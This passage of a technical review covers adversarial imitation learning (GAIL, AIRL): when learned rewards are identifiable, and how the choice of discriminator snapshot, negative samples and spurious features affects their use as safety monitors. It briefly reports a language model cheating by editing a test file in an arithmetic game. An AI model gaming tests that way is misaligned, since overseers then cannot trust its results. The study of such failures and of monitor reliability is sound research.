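- The expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, and training reaches its global optimum, so that f equals the soft advantage.
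- The true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as its input.
- The environment is deterministic, so an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- The discount factor γ is greater than zero.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked directly if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and links also hold through chains of other states.

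The proof starts by setting the two expressions for f equal to each other:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Collecting the terms for the current state on the left gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′))

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so if two actions lead from s to different next states, V − h must be the same at both next states. Chaining these equalities extends this to every state, so V − h is constant, and so is g − r.

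The linking condition is easy to violate. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can only alternate between two states, which have no common predecessor. The condition also fails on a checkerboard where every move goes to an adjacent square, because each move changes the color of the square the agent is on. Adding a "stay" action makes the condition hold in both cases. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard robot simulations and Atari games satisfy it.

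An arm that can hold still gets many of its links this way, but a falling block can't hold still. Once the arm has dropped the block and can't catch it, the block will be lower and faster at the next instant whatever the arm does, and the states of that second instant can be reached only from those of the first. If γ is 0.9, adding 5 to g in the first instant and subtracting about 5.56 in the second leaves every decision unchanged, because the second change, discounted by γ, cancels the first. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this kind of adjustment to show that the linking condition is necessary. So g could rate the start of a drop as good, when an alarm would be most useful.

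Cao and colleagues also show that linking is not always sufficient. If an agent has only one available action and chance decides where it goes, every state may be linked, yet watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. Their corrected version requires either that the environment be deterministic or that each state have at least as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Under either condition, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

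There may also be no state-only reward to recover. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward can explain an expert's policy only if a system of equations has a solution, with one equation per state-action pair but only one unknown per state. If the recorded state leaves out grip force, the equations may have no solution for an operator who avoids squeezing the block too hard, but AIRL will still produce a g.

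Restricting g to the state can make imitation worse. On the simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, Fu and colleagues' state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that also used the action and 1,811 for the expert. The restriction helped when the environment changed. After they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant", a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, well above the −59 of GAIL's original policy but far below the 316 of a policy trained on the true reward.

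AIRL is also not guaranteed to reach the global optimum. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) ran a version of AIRL on the half-cheetah that reached only 19% of the expert's return. When they trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, its return was slightly below zero. The theorem does not apply to g after a run like that.

### A proposed replacement for the linking condition

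Two papers from 2024 defend AIRL with a different condition on the environment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, average the environment's transition probabilities over the expert's actions. The result is a matrix P that gives the chance of moving from each state to every other. They argue that AIRL recovers the reward if γ is close to 1 and the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states. (I is the identity matrix, and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows.)

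Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient. They use random matrix theory to argue that very large environments almost always meet it. They attribute AIRL rewards' poor transfer to new environments to variance in the reinforcement learning algorithm, not AIRL's design.

However, the agent that can only alternate between two states is a counterexample. The rows of its P are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the rows of P − I are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rank is 1, as the condition requires. But the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes, so it behaves the same way under every state-only reward, and no method could recover the reward by watching it. The condition fails because it averages over actions, which removes the differences between actions in the same state that reveal the reward.

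The random-matrix argument therefore can't restore the guarantee, no matter how often large environments meet the rank condition. Its basic model also differs from a robot arm because it draws transition probabilities at random, so any state can follow any other, whereas an arm moves only to nearby positions. The paper does extend the analysis to cases with some prior knowledge, such as the location of obstacles.

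Both papers also recommend training AIRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and using soft actor-critic (SAC) only to train a new policy on the finished reward. SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive an extra term in SAC-trained rewards that depends on the policy, and therefore on the original environment. Their derivation assumes that the expert maximizes reward alone while the learner also receives the bonus. If both receive the same bonus, as in Fu and colleagues' theory, the extra term cancels. The derivation therefore doesn't show that SAC is always unsuitable for training AIRL, though the advice may still be sound, since both papers report better transfer when PPO trains AIRL and SAC trains the new policy.

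### What the demonstrations leave open

The theorem needs so many assumptions because demonstrations contain too little information to determine a reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for any expert policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and v its value function. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones. For 16 states and 4 actions, the reward has 64 numbers and the policy determines only 48 of them. The other 16 can take any values, so a method has to settle them by assumption, as AIRL does by making g depend only on the state.

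Rewards that depend on the next state are even less certain. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations constrain only the average of such rewards over an action's possible outcomes, and only up to shaping. Suppose a release sets the block down safely nine times in ten, for a reward of +1, and chips it one time in ten, for a reward of −9. The average is zero, so a reward of zero for both outcomes would explain the operator's behavior equally well. A monitor using the zero reward would give a chipped block the same score as an intact one.

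This freedom also affects transfer. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different effects in a new environment, the demonstrations do not constrain its average reward there. Even new gripper pads could cause this by changing how the block slips. The result applies to rewards that depend on the next state, but not to those that depend only on the current state.

Demonstrations from a different environment can resolve these ambiguities, but more from the same environment won't, since the results already assume unlimited data. Cao and colleagues prove that if an expert with one fixed reward acts in two sufficiently different environments, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. For the arm, an engineer might record the operator once with the usual gripper and once with slipperier pads.

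*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which environments to use. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks those that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, this considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed. The method is promising for monitors, but it requires an expert who can demonstrate the task under several conditions.

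Another approach is to assume more about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a simple structure, and its learned rewards produced near-optimal policies in two altered grid worlds. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from all those that fit, and bounds the error in estimating that reward from limited data. The selected reward may still differ from the expert's actual reward.

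### Using g in an alarm

For a monitor, g is the best of the five outputs if its conditions are at least roughly met. Because g includes an unknown constant, zero has no special meaning, and the engineer has to set the threshold using episodes with known outcomes. The constant also shifts summed scores more in longer episodes. If it is 0.5, it adds 14 to the total for a 28-step episode and 6.5 for a 13-step one. Averaging scores per step avoids this problem.

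The scale of g depends on how consistent the expert is. If an operator chooses the better of two actions 90% of the time, the inferred gap in value between the actions is 2.2. A more consistent operator with the same priorities might choose it 99% of the time, which implies a gap of 4.6. A threshold tuned on one operator's demonstrations may therefore not suit a monitor trained on another's.

Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL's training loss leaves out the absorbing state, the final state in which nothing further happens, so the discriminator can't learn a reward for it. If the simulation stops when the block hits the floor, g may never learn to give a low reward when the block is there.

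A command also can't affect a state-only g until it has changed the state. When the arm opens its gripper too early, f can fall at once because it scores the action, but g can fall only after the block starts to move. The shaping term h may give some warning too, because it should fall as the grip loosens and the task becomes less likely to succeed. But f and h would also fall at the start of the safe detour. An engineer can record such a detour and plot all three outputs. If g falls as sharply as h, g probably still contains shaping.

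## Choosing the training snapshot and the negative samples

Every output of a GAIL or AIRL discriminator also depends on when the engineer saved its weights. The last snapshot can be a very bad monitor. Engineers would naturally keep it because it is still on disk when training ends and it belongs to the best policy.

### How old mistakes come to score well

Each policy update changes what the discriminator has to tell apart. At first, it separates the operator's grasps from attempts in which the arm swings past the block. Hundreds of updates later, the arm grasps almost as well as the operator, and only small differences remain.

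This change alone can reverse the scores, as it did for harmful behavior C, and it can do the same for ordinary mistakes. In the earlier lifting example, suppose the policy's average lift rises from 5 cm to 11 cm, slightly above the operator's 10 cm, with the same spread. The ideal logit then changes from 1.25 × (height in cm − 7.5) to −0.25 × (height in cm − 10.5). The score of a 5 cm lift, the early policy's typical mistake, rises from 0.04 to 0.80, while the score of the operator's usual 10 cm lift falls from 0.96 to 0.53. The late discriminator scores the old mistake higher than the operator's usual lift, even though it estimates the density ratio perfectly.

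A real neural network also tends to lose what it learned from earlier data when it trains on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Once the arm has stopped swinging past the block, those swings are in neither data set, so the loss no longer constrains their score. But the same weights produce all the scores, so updates for other behavior can still change the swings' score to any value.

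Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, write that GAIL's discriminator faces a new classification task at every iteration. They argue that it gives roughly correct rewards only to policies close to the one it was just trained against. The final discriminator was last trained against a policy that already performs well.

### A discriminator that preferred bad running

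Luo and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained a policy with GAIL and saved the discriminator every 5 iterations. They also trained a second policy from scratch on the task's true reward and kept the data from each iteration, which gave them batches of steadily rising quality. They then scored every batch with every saved discriminator, computing the share of samples with D below 0.5 (those correctly classified as not the expert's) and the average reward, −ln(1 − D).

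The early snapshots classified the low-quality data well, but the snapshots from the end of training did not, although they classified the high-quality data better. As a result, the converged discriminator gave bad running a higher average reward than good running. An alarm triggered by low scores from that snapshot would tend to go off during the good runs.

The problem occurred even though training succeeded. In the paper's check of its GAIL implementation, the HalfCheetah policy earned a return of 4,252, compared with the expert's 3,930. A good policy is therefore not evidence that the discriminator saved with it is good.

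The experiment covers one task and reports only batch averages, so it doesn't give an error rate for single episodes. It also doesn't show how much of the reversal is due to forgetting. Luo and colleagues attribute the reversal to forgetting, which fits the early snapshots' success on the same data, but the lifting example shows that a discriminator with nothing to forget can also reverse its ranking. Keeping old behavior among the negative samples should help whether or not forgetting is the cause.

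### Reward consistency

Luo and colleagues also measured how often a learned reward points in the right direction. They trained a new policy on the learned reward and compared its returns before and after each update:

reward consistency = (updates where the learned and true returns move in the same direction) / (all updates)

A value of 1 means the two returns always rise and fall together. A value well below 0.5 means the policy usually gets worse at the task when its learned reward rises.

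| Learned reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, converged discriminator | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, all past samples as negatives | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

DARL is the paper's own method. It saves a discriminator every 5 iterations for 500 iterations and averages the rewards from all 100.

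These figures come from environments with altered gravity. Each trajectory used one of 20 gravity values between −18.0 and −5.3 (Earth's is about −9.8), so a low figure may be due to the changed physics instead of the choice of snapshot. To address changed physics, DARL also includes a penalty that removes information about the next state from the discriminator's input, so the figures above 0.9 can't be attributed to the ensemble alone.

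Further experiments tested the ensemble without the penalty. Its reward could still train a new HalfCheetah policy under normal gravity, but under altered gravity the policy learned nothing. A single converged GAIL discriminator failed to bring a new policy up to expert level on any of the four tasks, even under normal gravity. So averaging snapshots helps with the problem of choosing one, but it doesn't make the score robust to a changed environment.

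A reward consistency of 0.92 also doesn't translate into a detection rate for a monitor. Reward consistency compares successive policies, not episodes, and each reward is tested on a different series of policies, the ones that reward produced.

### Keeping old behavior among the negatives

Taking negative samples only from the latest policy makes the reward address the policy's current mistakes. This is a clear advantage during training but not afterward, because a monitor has to recognize any mistake the deployed policy might make, including ones it made earlier in training and now rarely makes.

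A replay buffer keeps old samples and mixes them into the discriminator's training batches. An even mix of early and late negatives restores the right order in the lifting example, as it did for behaviors A, B and C. The ideal score is then 0.08 for the 5 cm lift and 0.68 for the operator's 10 cm lift. The order is still right if only a tenth of the negatives come from the early policy, with scores of 0.29 and 0.56.

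In Luo and colleagues' table, keeping all past samples improved consistency on three tasks but lowered it on HalfCheetah, from 0.63 to 0.33. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Its plain GAIL baseline had a buffer of 100,000 samples, about ten iterations' worth, so a buffer of that size was evidently not enough.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) adapted GAIL to learn from stored data, mainly so that it would need fewer samples. Recent work on language models also uses buffers to stabilize the discriminator. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps positive and negative examples from earlier iterations so that the training data shifts less. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov train a critic to pick out the expert's answer from a pair, and draw its training pairs from a buffer of all past answers.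 When they removed the buffer, the training reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps. They think the policy was cycling through patterns that the critic had forgotten.

Ma and colleagues, whose density-ratio theorem covers this kind of mixing, measured its effect on the discriminator in 2026. They drew half of each batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. Before each of 748 updates, they checked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above a fresh response from the current student.

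| Discriminator accuracy during training | Fresh negatives only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Checks below chance (0.5) | 6 | 1 |

An engineer who saved the weights during one of those dips would have a discriminator that usually scored the student's responses above the teacher's. Such dips were rarer with the pool, but the figures come from only one training run per method. Each discriminator was also trained against a different student, so differences between the students may explain part of the gap.

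Ma and colleagues then had both final discriminators score the same responses, eight for each of 128 new prompts. The average rank correlation within a prompt was 0.80, so the discriminators mostly agreed but ordered a fair number of the responses differently. These differences are direct evidence of a training artifact, since the only planned difference between the runs was the source of the negatives.

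How far back a buffer reaches matters more for a monitor than for training. Ma and colleagues' pool holds only the last 16 steps, about 2% of the run, which can stabilize the discriminator but can't keep training it on failures from the start of the run. A reservoir, which keeps a random sample of everything so far, can do both. But the score then depends on how long the policy spent at each stage of training, which has little to do with how dangerous its mistakes were.

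### Combining saved discriminators

An engineer who kept old discriminators but not the samples can still combine the discriminators' scores. DARL takes a simple average of the rewards. In the lifting example, the average over the early and late discriminators is 0.82 for the 5 cm lift and 1.96 for the 10 cm lift, which ranks them correctly. But nearly all of the 0.82 comes from the late discriminator, which scores short lifts too high.

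The density-ratio formula suggests another rule. Write o for the odds, D / (1 − D). If the negatives come in equal parts from n policies, the ideal odds satisfy

1/o = (1/o₁ + 1/o₂ + … + 1/oₙ) / n

where o₁ to oₙ are the ideal odds against each policy alone. The combined odds are the harmonic mean of the separate odds, so low values dominate. For the 5 cm lift, the odds are 0.044 and 3.96. Their harmonic mean is 0.087, which gives D = 0.08, exactly as if the discriminator had trained on both policies' samples.

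This suits a monitor, because one snapshot that gives a mistake a low score is enough to keep the combined score low. But one snapshot that wrongly gives good behavior a score near zero also lowers the combined score, and early snapshots are prone to this because they separate the two data sets easily. Luo and colleagues left rules other than the plain average to future work. With noisy snapshots, the plain average may well be safer.

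### When the policy's successes count as failures

Buffers and ensembles still label everything the policy does as 0, even when it succeeds. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) calls these successes false negatives.

In theory, a discriminator can still rank successes above failures when the policy's successes are labeled as negatives. Suppose the operator always succeeds, the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and their successes look identical. The ideal score is 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 0.53, for a success and 0 for a failure. But nine out of ten negatives are successes, and a real network can reduce its loss on them only by learning accidental differences from the demonstrations, such as a quirk in the operator's timing. As the policy improves, more of the training goes into learning these differences.

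Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, identify a related problem in the teacher-student setting that Ma and colleagues use. The loss trains the discriminator to score the teacher above the student, but a monitor would have to rank the student's own responses against each other. Cui and colleagues prove that for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses get the same score. In a 1,500-step run, about 15% of prompts had student scores that varied by less than a quarter of the overall standard deviation, and this share hardly changed during training. The proof shows that the loss doesn't protect the ranking, but it assumes that each score can be set independently. In practice the ranking need not disappear, because a real discriminator also tends to give higher scores to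 student responses that resemble the teacher's.

Żołna and colleagues used oracle filtering to measure the damage from false negatives. They trained agents in a simple grid world to follow written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". The discriminator took whole episodes as input. The experimenters used the environment's true reward to identify the agent's successful episodes and removed these from the negatives, changing nothing else. The agent never saw the true reward.

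| Task | Share of demonstrations | Success with plain GAIL | Success with oracle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 1/64 | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| Go to an object | All | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 1/64 | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Put one object next to another | 1/64 | 26.9% | 66.7% |
| Put one object next to another | All | 94.9% | 97.4% |

The full set for the first task had 125,000 demonstrations, so 1/64 of it is about 2,000. The gains are largest with few demonstrations. This is what we would expect if accidental features cause the trouble, because a small set is easier to memorize. The table reports the agents' success, not the discriminator's accuracy as a monitor. Still, the agents could hardly have improved this much unless the filtered discriminator gave them a better training signal.

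In the 90% example, filtering changes the ideal score to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. As with *DiVeR*, using only failures as negatives makes the score a closer measure of quality, so they are the best choice for a monitor when the engineer can get them. In simulation, the success check may take only a few lines of code, since the simulator tracks the block's position. The training run has also produced plenty of failures. An engineer who stored the rollouts could train a new classifier on demonstrations and failed episodes from the whole run, instead of reusing the leftover discriminator. The new classifier would avoid the moving target completely, but it would still carry the usual risk of missing new kinds of failure.

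An engineer without a success check may still be able to create examples of failure. Żołna and colleagues did this by pairing the agent's episodes with the wrong instructions. For example, an episode in which the agent walks to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball". They also added a second discriminator that learned to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With 1/64 of the demonstrations and no access to the true reward, the two together reached 98.9%, 96.5% and 98.2% on the three tasks. The method works only where one policy handles many goals, so it can't be used for an arm that always puts the same block on the same tray.

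### Training only against correct outputs

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, July 2026) makes the opposite choice and uses only the language model's correct outputs as negatives. A separate check, such as a set of unit tests, decides whether an output is correct. The model's reward is D for an output that passes and zero for one that fails.

The purpose is to make correct outputs look more like human work. Since the human examples and the negatives are both mostly correct, the discriminator has to distinguish them mainly by style and structure.

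As a training method, this works well:

- In fixing bugs in Python programs, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Training on the unit tests alone also raised accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program.
- In story writing, where another language model's preference served as the check, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%.
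- In an arithmetic game where the model could cheat by editing the test file, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of outputs. When the authors used ordinary fine-tuning followed by training on the flawed test, the model cheated more than 96% of the time.

The discriminator would be poor at detecting failures on its own. Neither of its training sets contains incorrect patches, so it has to extrapolate to score one. A monitor should run the correctness check first and use the discriminator only on patches that pass, as the training reward does.

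Putting the failures back into the negatives doesn't necessarily fix this. Damani and colleagues also trained a bug-fixing model on the discriminator's score alone, with incorrect patches among the negatives. The edits became small, but accuracy didn't improve. Their explanation is that the size of an edit is visible in the demonstrations, while its correctness is only implicit. That supports the typicality reading, at least for tasks where a wrong answer can look like a right one.

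Cheating in the arithmetic game could get a high score for the same reason as behavior C. About 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Suppose only 2% of the model's passing outputs contain it by the end of the run. An ideal discriminator trained against that model alone would score cheating at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 0.83, and honest solutions at 0.48. The real discriminator probably did better, since cheating stayed rare. One likely reason is that half its negatives came from a reservoir covering the whole run, including a brief period of cheating around step 30.

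### What to record before reusing a discriminator

A saved weights file contains none of this history, and much of it is impossible to reconstruct later. An engineer who might reuse a discriminator should record the following during training:

- **The iteration of the last real update.** Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the newest outputs falls below 80%, and *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, also freezes its discriminator at times. The final file may therefore hold weights from well before the end of training.
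- **Where the negatives came from.** This includes which policies supplied them, how well those policies performed, how far back the buffer reached, and whether anyone filtered out successes or failures.
- **The labels and proportions.** The record should state whether a high D means expert-like and how many samples of each class were in a batch.
- **The noise in the rollouts.** Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, a method for training legged robots, found that random variation in the policies' actions keeps the discriminator from overfitting, but that too much of it makes the reward less informative. A robot that runs without this noise after deployment may get different scores for that reason alone.
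- **The average logit on held-out demonstrations and on the current policy's samples.** A large, lasting gap means the discriminator separates the two sets too easily. A small gap doesn't prove that the policy is good. The *KlaskTron-IL* discriminator had an accuracy of 55–60% and a loss of 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a constant 0.5, yet its policy played badly.
- **The environment settings.** Luo and colleagues' results with altered gravity show why a later user needs to know the physics, the hardware and the version of the demonstrations.

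The engineer should also save snapshots at regular intervals and set aside episodes from the early, middle and late policies, each labeled as a success or a failure. Scoring those episodes with every snapshot takes minutes with a network this small, and it repeats Luo and colleagues' HalfCheetah test on the engineer's own task. A snapshot that ranks the early failures above the late successes should not be used in a monitor, even if the policy performs well.

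## Checking which features the score depends on

A snapshot can rank an engineer's saved episodes correctly and still depend on something unrelated to the task, such as the lighting when the operator recorded the demonstrations. The ranking may then fail if the lighting changes. The standard training loop doesn't prevent this, because the discriminator can lower its loss by using any difference between the two data sets.

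### How irrelevant features enter the score

Suppose the arm's discriminator takes camera images as input, and a lamp was on in 75% of the operator's images and 25% of an early policy's. The operator places the block gently 80% of the time, and the policy does so 20% of the time. If the lamp and the placement are independent within each data set, the ideal discriminator's odds are the placement ratio times the lamp ratio. A gentle placement with the lamp off has odds of 4 × 1/3, so D is 0.57. A clumsy placement with the lamp on has odds of 1/4 × 3, so D is 0.43, which is correctly lower than the score for the gentle placement.

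Now suppose the policy improves until it places the block gently 75% of the time. The ratios for gentle and clumsy placements move closer to 1, to 1.07 and 0.8, but the lamp's ratios are still 3 and 1/3. The gentle placement in the dark now scores 0.26, and the clumsy one under the lamp scores 0.71.

Both discriminators are ideal, so more data would not help. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) describes the same shift: as the policy gets better at the task, the discriminator has to rely more on spurious features, which separate the data but are unrelated to the task. The problem is worst for features the policy can't control, such as whether the lamp is on, because it can't learn to match them the way it can learn to match the operator's grasp.

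If the lamp stays off throughout deployment, all the ideal odds are divided by 3, and a threshold set on deployment runs would account for that. But if a real network already gets a low loss from an easy cue, learning about the grasp can lower that loss only a little. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) found that overfitted discriminators trained with image generators came to depend on only a handful of features.

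Cues can also come from the way engineers prepare the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues, who developed PDM for legged robots, map recorded human movements onto a robot's body. In the mapped movements, feet can slide along the ground or pass through it. A discriminator could learn that sliding feet mark a demonstration, and a monitor would then give this fault a high score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the mapped movements with ones that a simulated robot had actually performed, the gap between the average logits of the two data sets shrank on 10 of 12 motion clips, but only slightly. Such artifacts therefore probably accounted for only a small part of the difference between the data sets.

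Random noise in the expert's actions made more difference. Zhang and colleagues held a trained expert fixed, varied its noise, and kept the policy's noise at a standard deviation of 0.05. They used SHAP, which divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. With a noiseless expert, a few inputs got most of the credit. With expert noise of 0.05, the credit was spread most evenly and the logits were closest together. Both trends partly reversed at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of states that a noisy expert visits. The discriminator may also have used the amount of noise to tell the expert from the policy, which would explain why the data were hardest to separate when the two amounts matched.

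### Memorized demonstrations and shared cues

A discriminator can reach near-perfect training accuracy by memorizing individual demonstrations or by learning an irrelevant cue that they all share. Testing it on new demonstrations from the same setup can reveal the memorization but not the reliance on the cue.

Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. Plain GAIL learned to lift a red block, but it failed when they added two blocks that had no role in the task, because the discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations.

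Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers collected 25 extra demonstrations and scored them as training went on. The scores of the training demonstrations approached 1, while those of the new ones fell below 0.5, so the discriminator classified new expert behavior as the policy's. In the second, the researchers started the policy's training episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the episodes from the demonstrations. The policy then learned much better.

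Żołna and colleagues also created a shared cue by changing the color of the gripper in the demonstrations. GAIL's performance on the lifting task got worse, even though the training images had random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. Held-out demonstrations would not reveal this problem, because they would have the same recolored gripper and would probably score as high as the demonstrations used in training.

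*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), a language-model project from October 2026, ran into what looks like the same problem. Wang trained a critic to tell a model family's real reasoning traces from a generator's imitations. The first critic was smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps it had learned shortcuts, and it scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then made the critic at least as large as the generator. The account is a single paragraph with no figures and doesn't identify the shortcuts, so it is weak evidence about the right size for a critic. But it is a useful warning that high held-out accuracy doesn't show that a discriminator uses the right features.

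### What regularization can fix

Engineers usually respond to overfitting with regularization, which restricts what a network can learn. The largest comparison for adversarial imitation, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks and compared seven regularizers for the discriminator. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input, did best overall. Three others did only slightly worse: gradient penalties, which penalize steep slopes in the output; dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training; and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. On the four easiest tasks, regularization made little or no difference.

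It mattered more with human demonstrations, which Orsini and colleagues used for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. Smaller discriminators also worked better on these tasks. Orsini and colleagues infer that a person's idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit than those of a trained policy. Monitors built from human recordings are therefore likely to overfit more than tests with synthetic experts suggest.

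Regularization continues to help in newer work. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds a regularizer to the discriminator of an existing imitation method. This raised the policies' scores on four locomotion tasks by 3 to 6 points, including from 82.5 to 88.0 on the simulated Hopper.

General-purpose regularization is better at preventing memorization than at preventing reliance on shared cues. A restricted network has less capacity to store 100 block layouts, but it can still easily learn a gripper's color. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularization can even make the problem worse when the spurious feature is simpler than the relevant one. Regularization also can't make a discriminator ignore the positions of the extra blocks specifically, because the network must be able to locate blocks to judge the lift.

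Their own method, TRAIL, therefore gives the discriminator examples of what to ignore. It uses the first 10 frames of each episode, when neither the operator nor the policy has begun the task. Anything that separates the two sets of early frames, such as gripper color or block layout, must be irrelevant. Let G be the usual cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The discriminator then maximizes

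G(all frames) − 1[accuracy on early frames ≥ ½] · G(early frames)

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, the second term trains it to stop relying on whatever features it used to do so.

The table shows the best rewards in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. Augmentation means random distortions of the images, such as crops, rotations and changes in brightness. In every run, Żołna and colleagues also cut the policy's episodes short so that few successes ended up among the negatives.

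| Task | Method | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | GAIL | 115 | 165 |
| Lift a block | TRAIL | 165 | 155 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | GAIL | 5 | 30 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | TRAIL | 10 | 180 |

With the extra blocks, neither augmentation nor the early-frame constraint was nearly enough alone, but together they almost solved the task. The constraint still can't remove a cue that appears only later in an episode, such as the operator's habit of pausing before release.

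Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, take a similar approach for cases where the expert and the learner have different bodies or surroundings. They collect recordings in which neither attempts the task, and train the discriminator's internal features to contain almost no information about whether a recording came from the expert or the learner. On the demonstrations and policy data, they allow up to 1 bit, which is enough to identify the source with certainty when both are equally common. A limit of zero there would also prevent the features from representing progress on the task, because the expert usually gets further than the learner.

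*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) describes a training penalty that favors features whose relation to the label stays the same across settings, such as different operators. For each setting, the penalty is the squared slope of the loss with respect to w at w = 1, where w is a factor that multiplies the discriminator's output. If a larger w would lower the loss in one setting and a smaller w would lower it in another, the features are not equally informative in both.

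When SAC trained the policy, the penalty nearly doubled the return of GAIL's policies on the simulated Ant, from 2,163 to 4,291. With PPO on HalfCheetah, an ordinary gradient penalty did better, with a return of 4,118 against 2,788. On a navigation task, the best of four penalty strengths beat no penalty in seven of eight comparisons, but choosing the best strength after seeing the results favors the penalty. The method also needs the cue to vary. If the lamp was on in every demonstration and off in all the policy's data, its relation to the label is stable, so the penalty does not discourage the discriminator from using it.

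Most of these results measure the policies, not the discriminator. Żołna and colleagues tried an artificial discriminator that always gave 1 to the demonstrations and 0 to the policy. It would be worthless as a monitor because its score didn't depend on what the policy did. Yet policies trained with it earned about half of TRAIL's reward on the plain lifting task, presumably because the learning algorithm also replayed the demonstrations.

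A policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to the discriminator. In *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a robot policy's success rate stayed at about 26% with several versions of the discriminator. It reached 68.8% in a run that used one of the same discriminator designs but a higher learning rate for the policy. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not fully explain the improvement.

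### The KlaskTron-IL probe

An engineer can learn more by testing the discriminator directly. *KlaskTron-IL*, from November 2026, reports a simple test on a game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to hit a ball. The discriminator takes the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball, along with the commanded peg velocity. The researchers took recorded moments of expert play, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and scored each version again.

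The logit fell steadily as the distance from the ball grew, with a Spearman rank correlation of −1.0. Staying near the ball is sensible play, and the expert's training had rewarded it. The researchers suggest that probes like this could help engineers decide what to include in a hand-written reward, which seems reasonable.

But the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, so D ranged from 0.50 to 0.52. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it would still be −1.0 if the logit had ranged from 0 to 9. If the score is accurate as a density ratio, the situation with the highest score was only 9% more common in the expert's play than in the policy's.

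Whether a drop of 0.09 is enough for an alarm depends on how much other factors move the score. Suppose the logits of acceptable play have a standard deviation of 0.5 for unrelated reasons, and straying from the ball lowers the logit by 0.09 without changing the spread. If both groups follow bell curves, the AUC is 0.55, barely better than guessing. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the same drop would separate the groups almost perfectly, and a precisely set threshold would work. A perfect rank correlation between one feature and the score therefore doesn't show that a monitor has a usable signal.

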